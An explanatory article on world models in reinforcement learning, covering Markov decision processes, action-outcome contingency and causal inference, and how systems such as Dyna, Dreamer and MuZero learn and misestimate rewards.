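# World models in reinforcement learning: how agents learn what their rewards depend on

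## What it means to model the dependence of reward on action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying things and receiving a number, the reward, after each try. Researchers call the program the agent. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over time. Rewards are its only feedback, and nobody tells it which action was right. Programs built this way have beaten people at chess and Go.

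To model the dependence of reward on action is to use evidence from past actions to predict what will follow from each possible next action. According to an article in The Conversation, the pathologist William Thompson first considered in 1933 how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to patients, one after another, to cure the most people. The treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. At the start, the doctor doesn't know how the choice of treatment affects the chance of a cure, but each patient provides some evidence that the doctor can use to predict how the next patient would respond to either treatment.

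### The loop, and how to write it down

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, divides time into steps. At each step, the agent observes the state s (a description of its situation) and picks an action a. One step later, it receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. The transition function p(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function r(s,a) gives the average reward for taking action a in state s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the whole process as (S, A, p, r, γ), where S and A are the sets of states and actions and γ is a discount rate, explained below.

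The textbook illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go and recharge. If it searches on a low battery, it may run flat, in which case it has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3. The textbook leaves most of the quantities as letters, so the numbers below are made up.

| Battery | Action | Expected reward | Battery afterwards |
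| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Search | 2 | High or low, 0.5 each |
| High | Wait | 1 | High |
| Low | Search | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0 | Low 0.6, high 0.4 (after a rescue) |
| Low | Wait | 1 | Low |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | High |

The reward for searching is 2 in one state and 0 in the other, so it depends on the state as well as the action.

The Markov assumption is that the present state and action contain everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The textbook usefully treats this as a requirement on the state description. If the robot's risk of draining its battery depended on how long it had been out, "low" would be too coarse a state, and the designer would have to add the time since the last charge.

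A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule by which the agent chooses: the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. In a task with no natural end that sum can be infinite, so researchers usually discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever comes to 10. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

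Suppose the robot's battery is low and γ = 0.9. Waiting earns an immediate reward of 1, and recharging earns 0. Over two steps, waiting twice gives a discounted return of 1.9, while recharging and then searching gives 1.8. Over three steps, waiting gives 2.71, while recharging, searching, and searching again (or waiting, if the battery has dropped) gives about 3.02. Recharging is better over three steps because it changes the state in which the robot next acts. An agent that knew r(s,a) perfectly but knew nothing of p(s′|s,a) would keep waiting.

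### When the agent sees only part of the state

If the robot has an unreliable gauge and cannot read its charge directly, the process is a partially observable Markov decision process. The state still determines what happens, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. A single observation is no longer enough to act on, so in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes a policy that takes in the whole history of observations and actions.

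An agent can compress that history into a belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that its battery is high or low, and its gauge reads "full" 80% of the time when the battery is high and 30% of the time when it is low. After one "full" reading, the probability of a high battery is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. In principle, the belief state contains all the information the best policy needs, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes computing it and the policy that goes with it as "wildly intractable", so working systems use approximations.

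Zhu adds that even if an agent can see the physical state perfectly, its history remains useful as long as the environment is unfamiliar, because past transitions are evidence about how the environment works. The robot may be uncertain about its battery level or about the values in the table above.

### Storing values and predicting consequences

Someone who already knew p and r could compute the best policy without taking any actions, using a family of methods called dynamic programming. A learning agent starts without knowing either, and it can respond in two ways.

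A model-free agent never estimates p or r. It keeps a number for each state and action, the action value q(s,a), which is the return to expect from taking a in s and then carrying on with its policy. It adjusts these numbers in the light of the rewards it gets, and picks the action with the highest one. A model-based agent estimates how the environment responds and works out from that what each action would lead to. Whatever lets it predict future observations and rewards for actions it might take is its world model, and the part that predicts reward is its reward model. (Usage varies a good deal. Zhu lists video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models, and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.)

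The two agents can behave identically in a familiar environment, but they behave differently when something changes. Suppose the entrance to a maze offers a left and a right turn. The left turn leads to junction X, where the box on the left holds a reward of 0 and the box on the right holds 4. The right turn leads to junction Y, with boxes worth 2 and 3. After enough runs, both agents go left and then right, and collect 4. The experimenter then places each agent directly in the box that used to hold 4, where it now finds a reward of 1.

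| Turn | Value before the change | Model-free agent, after | Model-based agent, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrance, left | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Entrance, right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X, right | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Y, left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y, right | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model-based agent has changed one entry in its reward model and recalculates its values from it. On its next run it turns right at the entrance and collects 3. The model-free agent has learned nothing it can use, because it stores values only for turns and it made no turn, so it goes left again. If it updates each value by looking one step ahead, then even at the highest possible learning rate, the first run corrects only the value of the right turn at X, and the second corrects the value of the left turn at the entrance. The agent first takes the better route on the third run. With the smaller learning rates used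 in practice, it needs many more runs.

Adams and Dickinson ran a very similar experiment on rats in 1981. They trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, took the lever away, and gave one group free pellets followed by injections of a drug that causes nausea, until those rats stopped eating the pellets. Then they put the lever back, disconnected from the dispenser. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them sick. They seem to have combined "pressing brings pellets" with "pellets are now bad". Most researchers accept that explanation, though some have argued that model-free processes could produce the same behavior. In a follow-up by Adams, the same treatment sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500.

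Model-free agents have some advantages over agents that plan with a world model. Looking up a stored value takes little computation, and an agent that plans from a faulty model will make faulty plans. But only an agent with some representation of what leads to what can use a new fact about reward to change its choices before it has tried the actions affected.

### What counts as dependence

Suppose a rat receives a pellet in 60% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and in 40% of the seconds in which it doesn't. Over 100 seconds of pressing, the rat gets about 60 pellets, but it would have gotten about 40 without pressing.

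Researchers who study animal learning measure this with a quantity called ΔP ("delta P"), the difference between the probability of the outcome after the action and its probability without it:

ΔP = P(r|a) − P(r|not a) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

ΔP runs from +1, where the outcome always occurs with the action and never without it, to −1, where the action reliably prevents the outcome. According to *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, ΔP differs from an ordinary correlation coefficient in that it applies to events that either happen or do not, and it measures the relationship only from action to outcome.

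For an agent with a single state and a reward of 1 per pellet, ΔP equals r(s, press) minus r(s, not press), and the agent should base its choice on that difference. If a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.6 when it presses the lever and 0.4 when it doesn't, and the effort of pressing subtracts 0.25, then pressing nets 0.35 and not pressing nets 0.4. The rat should stop pressing, even though most presses produce a pellet.

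To test whether animals track ΔP, the difference an action makes to the chance of reward, or only how often the action is rewarded, experimenters "degrade" the contingency. They leave the action's chance of reward alone and add free rewards. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had a 1-in-20 chance of a pellet for the first press in any one-second period. The experimenters then began delivering one type of pellet with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. This reduced ΔP to zero for the lever that earned that type of pellet. Pressing the other lever remained the only way to get its pellet, so any general effect of free food, such as a fuller stomach, would show up there too.

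A study of marmosets, *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, used a milder version, closer in form to the 0.6 and 0.4 lever. Juice came with probability 0.1 in a second with a response and 0.05 in a second without one, which leaves a ΔP of 0.05. *Controlling one's world* counted marmosets as goal-directed if they responded less when the free juice was the same juice the response earned than when it was a different one. The marmosets met this test before the experimenters manipulated their brains.

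Sensitivity to ΔP shows that an animal's behavior follows the difference its action makes, but not that the animal predicts consequences. A model-free agent that stored one value for responding and another for holding off would also slow down after enough experience with free juice. Showing prediction requires a test without new trials, such as the one with the nauseated rats.

ΔP is also limited because it compares two observed frequencies, while the claim that pressing *causes* pellets is about what would happen if the press came about independently of everything else going on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. P(r|a) is the probability of reward given that the agent was seen to take action a, and P(r|do(a)) is the probability of reward if something sets the action to a from outside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains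 that each variable in a causal model has an equation that normally determines its value, and that do(a) replaces the action's equation with a constant. If the rat normally presses when a light is on, then under do(press) it presses whether the light is on or off, and the rest of the model runs as before.

Reward depends causally on the action, then, if

P(reward | do(a)) ≠ P(reward | do(not a)).

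ΔP estimates the difference between the two sides. The estimate is sound unless the action and the reward share a hidden cause, called a confounder; *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about the two kinds of probability in general. Confounding is hardly a problem in the lever experiments, because the experimenter sets both probabilities directly. For the same reason, *Impaired awareness of action-outcome contingency and causality during healthy ageing*, which reports a similar task with human participants, can equate a ΔP of zero with an action that has no causal effect.

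Much causal analysis concerns one treatment given once. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) observes that a policy instead guides a sequence of decisions. For an agent that will act many times, the definition must therefore cover the return, which is the whole discounted sum of rewards, as well as the next reward. The effect of action a on the return is how much that sum changes if the agent takes a now and then follows its policy. Compared with a fruitless search, the can-collecting robot's trip to the charger has no effect on the next reward but a large effect on the return.

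### Where the reward comes from

So far, the environment has given the agent a number that the agent knows is its reward, and the agent has only had to learn which actions bring more of it. The textbook deliberately adopts this picture. It treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent, and it places the reward computation outside because that computation defines the task, even though in an animal or a robot it presumably happens inside the body. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it.

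This convention is sensible for proving theorems. A physical agent, however, receives only a signal, such as a voltage on a wire or a digit in a camera image, and has to interpret that signal to predict it. The signal does not come with a description of what in the world it measures, so the agent can form competing hypotheses about its source.

Researchers who study biological learning face a related difficulty. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield compare an animal with a program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man. The program receives changes in the score directly, through an input reserved for reward. A person playing the same game must read the score off the screen like everything else. Animals in nature have no score at all, and it is not obvious that they have any channel for external reward apart from their ordinary senses, since the taste of an apple and the warmth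 of an embrace are sensations. Juechems and Summerfield conclude that the value of a stimulus must be "inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world", and they call this the reward paradox.

The standard reply is that evolution designed the reward function. Inherited mechanisms turn certain sensations into an internal signal, which serves as the external reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger, fatigue and other basic drives, but question whether it covers the many other things that affect value. A hamburger is worth less to someone who has just eaten, and a model can account for that by treating the state of the stomach as part of the environment. It is also worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to believe that moods and moral convictions are part of the environment too.

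Juechems and Summerfield build on older theories of homeostasis, the regulation of the body around set levels. They propose that an animal represents its current internal state and a desired one, and that reward is the reduction in the distance between them: R = (distance before) − (distance after). An animal short of 3 units of water and 1 unit of food is √10, or about 3.16, from its target in straight-line distance. One unit of water reduces the distance to √5, for a reward of about 0.93, while one unit of food reduces it to 3, for a reward of about 0.16. If the shortages were reversed, the two rewards would be too, even though the food and water are the same. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that this account is incomplete, since animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin-sweetened water that has no nutritional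 value.

How paradoxical this is depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the agent is only the learning machinery, the rest of the brain is part of its environment. *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rehn, 2021) draws the boundary there. It treats reward as a special dimension of the state, and the brain's reward system as a special part of the environment whose output the learning system tries to maximize. The textbook formalism then still applies, even to moods, but reward becomes another physical quantity, produced by machinery that the agent can model just as it models the weather or a lever.

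## Learning to predict rewards: from counting outcomes to learned simulators

An agent that starts out knowing neither p(s′|s,a) nor r(s,a) can estimate both by counting. Each time it takes action a in state s, it records the next state and the reward. If N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried a in s, and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those tries that led to s′, its estimates are

p̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

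r̂(s,a) = (sum of the rewards received after a in s) / N(s,a)

Suppose the can-collecting robot has searched ten times on a low battery. Seven times it found cans and kept some charge, for a reward of 2, and three times it ran flat, for a reward of −3. It estimates a 0.7 chance that the battery stays low and an average reward of (14 − 9)/10 = 0.5. The true values are 0.6 and 0. If the robot runs flat on an eleventh search, the estimated reward moves by one eleventh of the gap between the new reward and the old estimate, to 0.5 + (−3 − 0.5)/11, or about 0.18. As the counts grow, each new observation moves the estimates less.

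How long an error in the table lasts depends on whether it overestimates or underestimates an action's reward. There is about a 22% chance that the robot's first three low-battery searches all go well, in which case the table puts the risk of a rescue at zero. The robot then keeps searching on a low battery until it eventually gets stranded, and the estimate improves. If the very first search ends in a rescue, the table gives searching an average reward of −3. A robot that always takes the best-looking action will never search on a low battery again, so the −3 stays even if it is wrong. An agent corrects overestimates by acting on them, but only if it acts in the real environment, which some of the systems below never do during training.

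### Dyna: rehearsing on a learned model

An agent with such a table could recompute its whole policy after every step, but that takes too long in anything but a tiny environment. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, proposed a family of designs called Dyna, which learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent repeats four steps:

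1. It takes an action in the world and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates the stored value of that action.
3. It records the outcome in its model.
4. It picks some states and actions it has tried before, looks up in the model what followed, and updates their values as though the same thing had just happened again.

The maze from the previous section, where the reward in the best box fell from 4 to 1, shows what the fourth step adds. Take a Dyna agent that has found the new reward but made no turn since, with a model that stores rewards by box, a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting. Each rehearsed step moves a stored value halfway toward a target, which is the predicted reward plus the best value available afterwards. If the agent happens to rehearse the two relevant turns alternately, its values change like this:

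| Rehearsed step | Target | Old value | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, right | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Entrance, left | 2.5 | 4 | 3.25 |
| X, right | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Entrance, left | 1.75 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

The right turn at the entrance is worth 3, so the agent will turn right on its next real run. Dyna-Q picks the steps it rehearses at random, so it would usually need more than four, but rehearsal requires only computation.

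Rehearsal can save a lot of real experience. On a standard test maze, according to the course notes *RL-Book Ch8*, an agent that rehearsed found the best path in 3 runs, while one that didn't took about 25. But rehearsal also exposes the agent to biases in the model, as Machado notes in lecture slides on the method. The basic Dyna-Q has an obvious bias because its table assumes a deterministic environment. For a low-battery search, it would store a reward of either 2 or −3, whichever came last, and rehearse that outcome until the next real search. Storing counts of each outcome fixes this problem.

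### Dreamer: a model that predicts its own summaries

Tables of counts don't work when observations are images. A 64 × 64 color picture contains 12,288 numbers, and an agent moving through a three-dimensional game almost never sees the same picture twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. The agent has to learn which differences between pictures matter so that it can treat similar ones alike.

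The Dreamer systems do this with neural networks. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. It consists of a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates the return from each state. The world model has these parts:

- A recurrent network keeps a memory h of what has happened so far. It computes the new memory from the old one, the last latent state z and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
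- An encoder compresses the current image, given hₜ, into the latent state zₜ, a set of discrete codes.
- A dynamics predictor guesses zₜ from hₜ alone, without the image.
- A reward head predicts the reward from hₜ and zₜ, and a similar head predicts whether the episode continues.
- A decoder reconstructs the image from hₜ and zₜ.

All these parts train together on stored experience. One part of the loss penalizes the model for giving low probability to the actual image, the reward and whether the episode continued. Another part measures the gap between the dynamics predictor's output and the code the encoder computes from the image. This mainly trains the predictor to match the encoder, but it also trains the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, to produce codes that are easier to predict. Once the dynamics predictor is good, the model can run forward without images by using the predicted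 z at each step.

The reward head doesn't output a single number. It spreads probability over a fixed set of possible rewards, or bins, spaced closely near zero and ever more widely further out, and its prediction is the probability-weighted average. Suppose two neighboring bins stand at 0 and 1.72 and the actual reward is 1. The training target puts a weight of 0.42 on the lower bin and 0.58 on the upper one, since 0.58 × 1.72 ≈ 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

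loss = −0.42 log p(bin at 0) − 0.58 log p(bin at 1.72)

Here the size of each correction to the network depends only on the probabilities, so the same settings work for games that score in single points and games that score in thousands. With squared error, a reward of 1,000 would produce a far larger correction than a reward of 1.

To improve the policy, Dreamer takes a remembered situation, encodes it, and lets the actor choose an action. The world model produces the next latent state and a predicted reward, the actor chooses again, and so on for 16 steps. The critic estimates the total discounted reward after that. Even distant rewards matter to this estimate, because with DreamerV3's discount rate of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps ahead still counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. The actor then raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return than the critic predicted,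 and lowers the probability of the others. When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples actions from the actor and does no planning.

So the actor learns from predicted rewards, and real rewards affect it only by training the reward head and the critic. Hafner and colleagues found that a randomly initialized reward head and critic could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning, so they start both with output weights of zero. They also train the critic partly on real stored rewards, to help in environments where reward is hard to predict.

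DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task and matched or beat specialized methods on most of the benchmarks Hafner and colleagues tried, which covered more than 150 tasks. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player must make a series of tools to mine a diamond. The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, the last being the diamond, plus tiny amounts for health gained or lost. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human data. The researchers made the game easier by letting the agent craft an item with a single action and break blocks in a few steps instead of hundreds. Without the faster block breaking, an agent acting at random would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of holding the button long enough to break one block of wood.

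Hafner and colleagues tested what the latent state depends on by stopping some of the training signals from shaping it. Blocking the signal from image reconstruction hurt performance more than blocking the signals from reward and value prediction, so learning to predict what the world looks like helped the agent more in these tasks than learning to predict reward.

### Dreamer 4: learning without the environment

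Dreamer 4 learns to predict video before it learns to predict rewards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained a video model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then added a policy head, which learned to copy the players, and a reward head, which used the recordings' event labels to learn to detect when a player had completed one of 20 tasks. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the video model, so the agent did not play the actual game until it was tested.

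In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and trained only to copy the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Dreamer 4's 0.7% isn't comparable with DreamerV3's record, because DreamerV3 could practice in the game with simplified controls, while Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard.

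The video model needed surprisingly few labeled actions. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but supplied actions for only 100 hours. This achieved 85% to 100% of the gain in prediction quality that came from supplying all the actions, depending on the measure. The model apparently learned most of how the game works from the video alone, and needed the labels mainly to learn what each key does.

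An agent that learns offline can't correct its reward predictions through real experience, as the can-collecting robot did. If the reward head overestimates the reward in some unusual state, the policy will learn to go there in the video model, and the mistake will remain. Dreamer 4 partly guards against this by penalizing the policy for moving too far from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the players. This keeps the policy mostly in situations that human play covers, where the predictions are likely to be good.

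*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proposes a variant of Dreamer that follows several imagined paths in parallel and keeps incompatible futures separate. Dreamer itself draws only one latent state at each step, so it follows a single path even though its model assigns probabilities to many. If a door might hide either a prize or a trap, that path contains only one of them.

### MuZero and value equivalence

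MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, discards the images altogether. It encodes the present observation into a latent state, and its dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a reward. A further function outputs a value and a suggested policy for each latent state. There is no decoder, and nothing in training requires the latent state to resemble the world. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), the loss for a model unrolled K steps ahead is just

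loss = Σₖ (policy error + value error + reward error), for k = 0 to K.

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions in the learned model and explores the most promising ones further. Its policy is trained to match the moves selected by the search, and its value estimates are trained on targets that combine real rewards with the results of earlier searches. MuZero matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi, even though its search was not given the rules.

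The principle that explains why such a model can work is value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the right answer whenever someone asks for the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

E[r + γv(s′)] in the model = E[r + γv(s′)] in the environment.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, worth 4, or state Z, worth 0. A model that always predicts a third state, W, worth 2, gets the next state wrong every time but gives the correct expected value of 2. For now, it works as well for choosing actions as an accurate model would. If the agent later learns to act better in Z, so that Z is also worth 4, the action becomes worth 4, but the model still gives 2 unless it changes.

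More policies and value functions therefore put more constraints on the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that these constraints shrink the set of adequate models until only the true transition function is left. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses a weaker condition, which requires a model to be right only about the actual values of policies. It also shows that a simplified version of MuZero's loss puts an upper bound on how far a model can be from meeting this condition.

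In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close trained models come to meeting this condition. They trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in deterministic versions. They then compared the model's predicted return for a sequence of actions with the actual return.

For the agent's own policy, the predictions were nearly perfect one or two steps ahead and grew steadily worse over the five or ten steps the model was trained to predict. They were worse for other behavior. When He et al. evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games, the errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and the errors were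 large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This seriously limits planning, because an agent can't use planning to find a better policy if its model predicts that policy's value poorly.

Finally, He and colleagues tested planning itself. MuZero's search normally favors moves that its policy network suggests. When they made it treat all moves equally, it worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The test was harsh because they had also removed the value network and scored positions by random play inside the model, for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, where training had covered ten. But guided searches also scored positions by random play, and they improved on the policy network by much more when they used the real game instead of the model. Model error was clearly limiting what planning could achieve.

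Still, the complete MuZero system played substantially better when planning by search than without it throughout training. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by providing a richer way to represent values and policies, much as in model-free agents that seem to plan. They caution that their results may not apply to systems trained with other losses, such as Dreamer's image reconstruction loss.

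### Where reward prediction goes wrong

How much harm does a wrong model do? Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the part that comes from the reward model from the part that comes from the transition function. If the reward model is never wrong by more than ε_rew, and the predicted next state is never further than ε_dyn from the true one, then for any policy

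error in the return ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C · ε_dyn

C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The L terms measure how sharply an output can change when its input changes a little: L_f for the next state, L_r for the reward and L_π for the policy's action. The formula applies only to deterministic environments where γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 at every step can change the return by at most 1. With L_f = 0.6, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.5, C is about 71, so a state error of 0.1 could change the return by up to 7. The state error can have a larger effect because it carries over into every later state, while a reward error affects only one step's reward. These figures are worst cases; the bound held in all 525 simulated tests, but the typical error was about 65 times smaller.

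The same paper shows that the kind of reward error matters as much as its size. In the lever example from the previous section, pressing nets 0.35 and not pressing nets 0.4. If a reward model adds random noise that averages zero, enough imagined trials will still show that not pressing is better, even if the noise is much larger than the 0.05 difference. If the model instead overrates pressing by 0.1, pressing appears to net 0.45, and more imagined trials only make the agent surer of the wrong answer. An error that raised both options equally would do no harm. Timor and colleagues prove more generally that, for a standard method of improving policies, noise slows learning but averages out, while a bias that favors some behaviors over others remains however many imagined trials the agent runs.

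Rare rewards cause a more basic problem. If one step in 10,000 brings a reward, a reward head that always predicts zero is right 99.99% of the time, but a policy trained on its predictions can't learn which actions lead to reward. Designers respond by increasing the share of successes in the training data. Half of Dreamer 4's training data at this stage came from sequences in which a player completed a task. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, draws a quarter of each batch from stretches of experience that contain a success. These precautions don't measure how badly a reward head would do without them.

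Training on extra successes can also introduce a bias. Suppose digging at a certain kind of rock uncovers a diamond 1% of the time. If half the training examples come from successes and half are a fair sample, diamonds appear in about 50% of them, and a model trained on them will predict a diamond about half the time. Dreamer 4 avoids this by training its video predictions only on the fair sample, which Hafner and colleagues say prevents "optimistic generations". The reward head can safely be trained on the extra successes as long as the recording clearly shows whether the player has the diamond, because the recording then nearly determines the reward.

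A model can also learn cues that accompany reward but don't cause it. Dreamer 4's video model receives no information about which task the player is attempting. If it did, it could learn that diamonds tend to appear when someone is looking for them, and then predict diamonds whatever the player does. Hafner and colleagues call this causal confusion. They did not measure it in the reward head, but a test of the video models shows something close to it. A person tried to complete 16 small tasks inside each model, such as building a wall, and completed 14 in Dreamer 4 but 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would often generate a whole structure that nobody had built, presumably because a few blocks in its training videos were usually the start of one. The test scored images, but a reward head given Oasis's images would have predicted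 reward for a wall the player never built.

Searching for good actions causes a third problem. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and a model's estimates of them are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5, or about 3.2 if there are 1,000 actions. Choosing the highest estimate selects for overestimates, and the largest overestimate tends to grow as the search covers more actions. Timor and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and others on reward models that stand in for a more trusted measure. The gap between the two scores widened as optimization against the stand-in increased.

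He and colleagues measured the errors a planner encounters in its learned model, using MuZero. Early in training on Cart Pole, search without guidance from the policy network spent more time on actions to which that network assigned low probability, and its predictions along those paths had larger errors than those of the guided search. Because they measured only the size of the errors, their result doesn't establish that the search favored overestimates in particular. It does show that MuZero needs its policy network both for speed and to keep the search where the model is accurate. The penalty in Dreamer 4 plays a similar role. In both systems, this protection also makes it harder to discover good behavior that is very different from what the agent, or the people it learned from, already did.

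### Language and video models as simulators

Until recently, researchers usually trained a new world model for each environment. They can now start from large language and video models, which already contain a lot of general knowledge. Zhu explains that a language model trained only to predict the next word might still serve as a world model, because text is full of accounts of what people did and what happened next. Learning to predict the consequence from the situation and the action is the same task as learning a transition function, and learning to predict the action from the situation is the same task as learning a policy. *Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4 with language models, which developers first pretrain broadly and then train with reinforcement learning on generated text. In a language model, one network acts as both the policy and the world model.

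*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, argues that software agents often need to predict something other than the next physical state, such as what a command on a website would return or whether a plan would accomplish the task. The survey therefore widens "world model" to "world proxy", which covers anything grounded in the real environment that gives an agent feedback it would otherwise have to get by acting, including models that supply rewards or check results. An agent can consult a proxy before a single decision or train on its output, or the two can improve together as real results come in. The survey warns that a proxy's mistakes do more harm the more deeply its feedback shapes the agent, and that a confidently wrong proxy can be worse than none.

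Learned simulators are appealing in robotics because real trials are slow and can break things. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that trains a robot policy inside a video model. The policy takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. The video model predicts the frames that would follow and a reward of 1 or 0.

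Putting the simulator and the reward in one model creates a risk that Dyna's table of real outcomes doesn't have. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a gripper will hold a wet glass. It will generate frames of the glass going into the cupboard, and it will probably also predict success, because both outputs depend on the same error about how grippers work. Only a trial with a real glass would reveal the error. A separate reward model would not necessarily help, since it would be scoring frames in which the glass does go into the cupboard.

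World-VLA-Loop brings in that kind of evidence by feeding the updated policy's trials back into the video model. It does so because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits, as He and colleagues found in MuZero. *DreamTest* (2026) puts a learned model to a less demanding use. It adapts Dreamer's world model to predict, from a description of a starting situation, whether a trained agent would fail there, so that testers can search for failures without running the real environment each time. The agent doesn't learn from these predictions, so it can't exploit their errors.

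## Telling what an action caused from what merely went with it

Dreamer 4 learned to predict rewards from recordings of people playing Minecraft. The players had reasons for what they did, and a learner that can't observe those reasons may credit an action with a reward that would have come anyway.

Suppose a machine is warm half the time. Its operator can see this, and presses the lever in 90% of warm trials and 10% of cold ones. A reward comes in 80% of warm trials and 20% of cold trials, whatever the lever does. On average, 200 trials would look like this:

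| Machine | Pressed | Of those, rewarded | Not pressed | Of those, rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Cold | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

Someone who has only the totals finds that P(r|press) = 0.74 and P(r|not press) = 0.26, so ΔP is 0.48. But if a coin toss decides when to press, only half the presses fall in warm trials, and

P(r|do(press)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

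The same sum gives 0.5 for not pressing, so the lever has no effect on the reward. The temperature is a confounder because it affects both the operator's choice and the reward.

A longer record would only make the 0.74 more precise. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend little time on problem sets and get the highest grades. This doesn't mean that a struggling student should do less work. Determining whether an action caused an outcome takes either outside knowledge about which causes are plausible or a different kind of data.

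The error can persist even after the learner starts to act. An agent that takes its first estimates from the totals and always chooses the action with the higher estimate will press every time. Like the robot that gave up low-battery searches after one rescue, it never tries the action it underrates. If the effort of each press subtracts 0.2 from the reward, the agent nets 0.3 per trial when it could get 0.5 by doing nothing.

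### Why an agent can learn from its own choices

An agent that tried both options for itself would find the right answer, because it can record everything its choice depended on. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* states the condition as a lemma. If X includes all the direct causes of the action, then

P(r | X = x, do(a)) = P(r | X = x, a).

The agent's action depends on its observations, including its memory, and on any randomness in its policy. That randomness is independent of the machine. So among trials in which the agent observed the same thing, those with a press and those without otherwise differ only by chance, and any systematic difference in reward was caused by the press.

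An agent that can't see the temperature presses equally often in warm and cold trials, and finds 0.5 whether or not it presses. An agent that can see the temperature must compare pressing with not pressing separately in warm trials and in cold ones. If it presses mostly when the machine is warm and pools its results, its totals will be misleading in the same way as the operator's.

The randomness matters too. If the agent pressed in every warm trial and no cold one, there would be no warm trials without a press to compare with the others. Because the operator makes exceptions 10% of the time, someone who knows the temperatures can see that the lever is useless.

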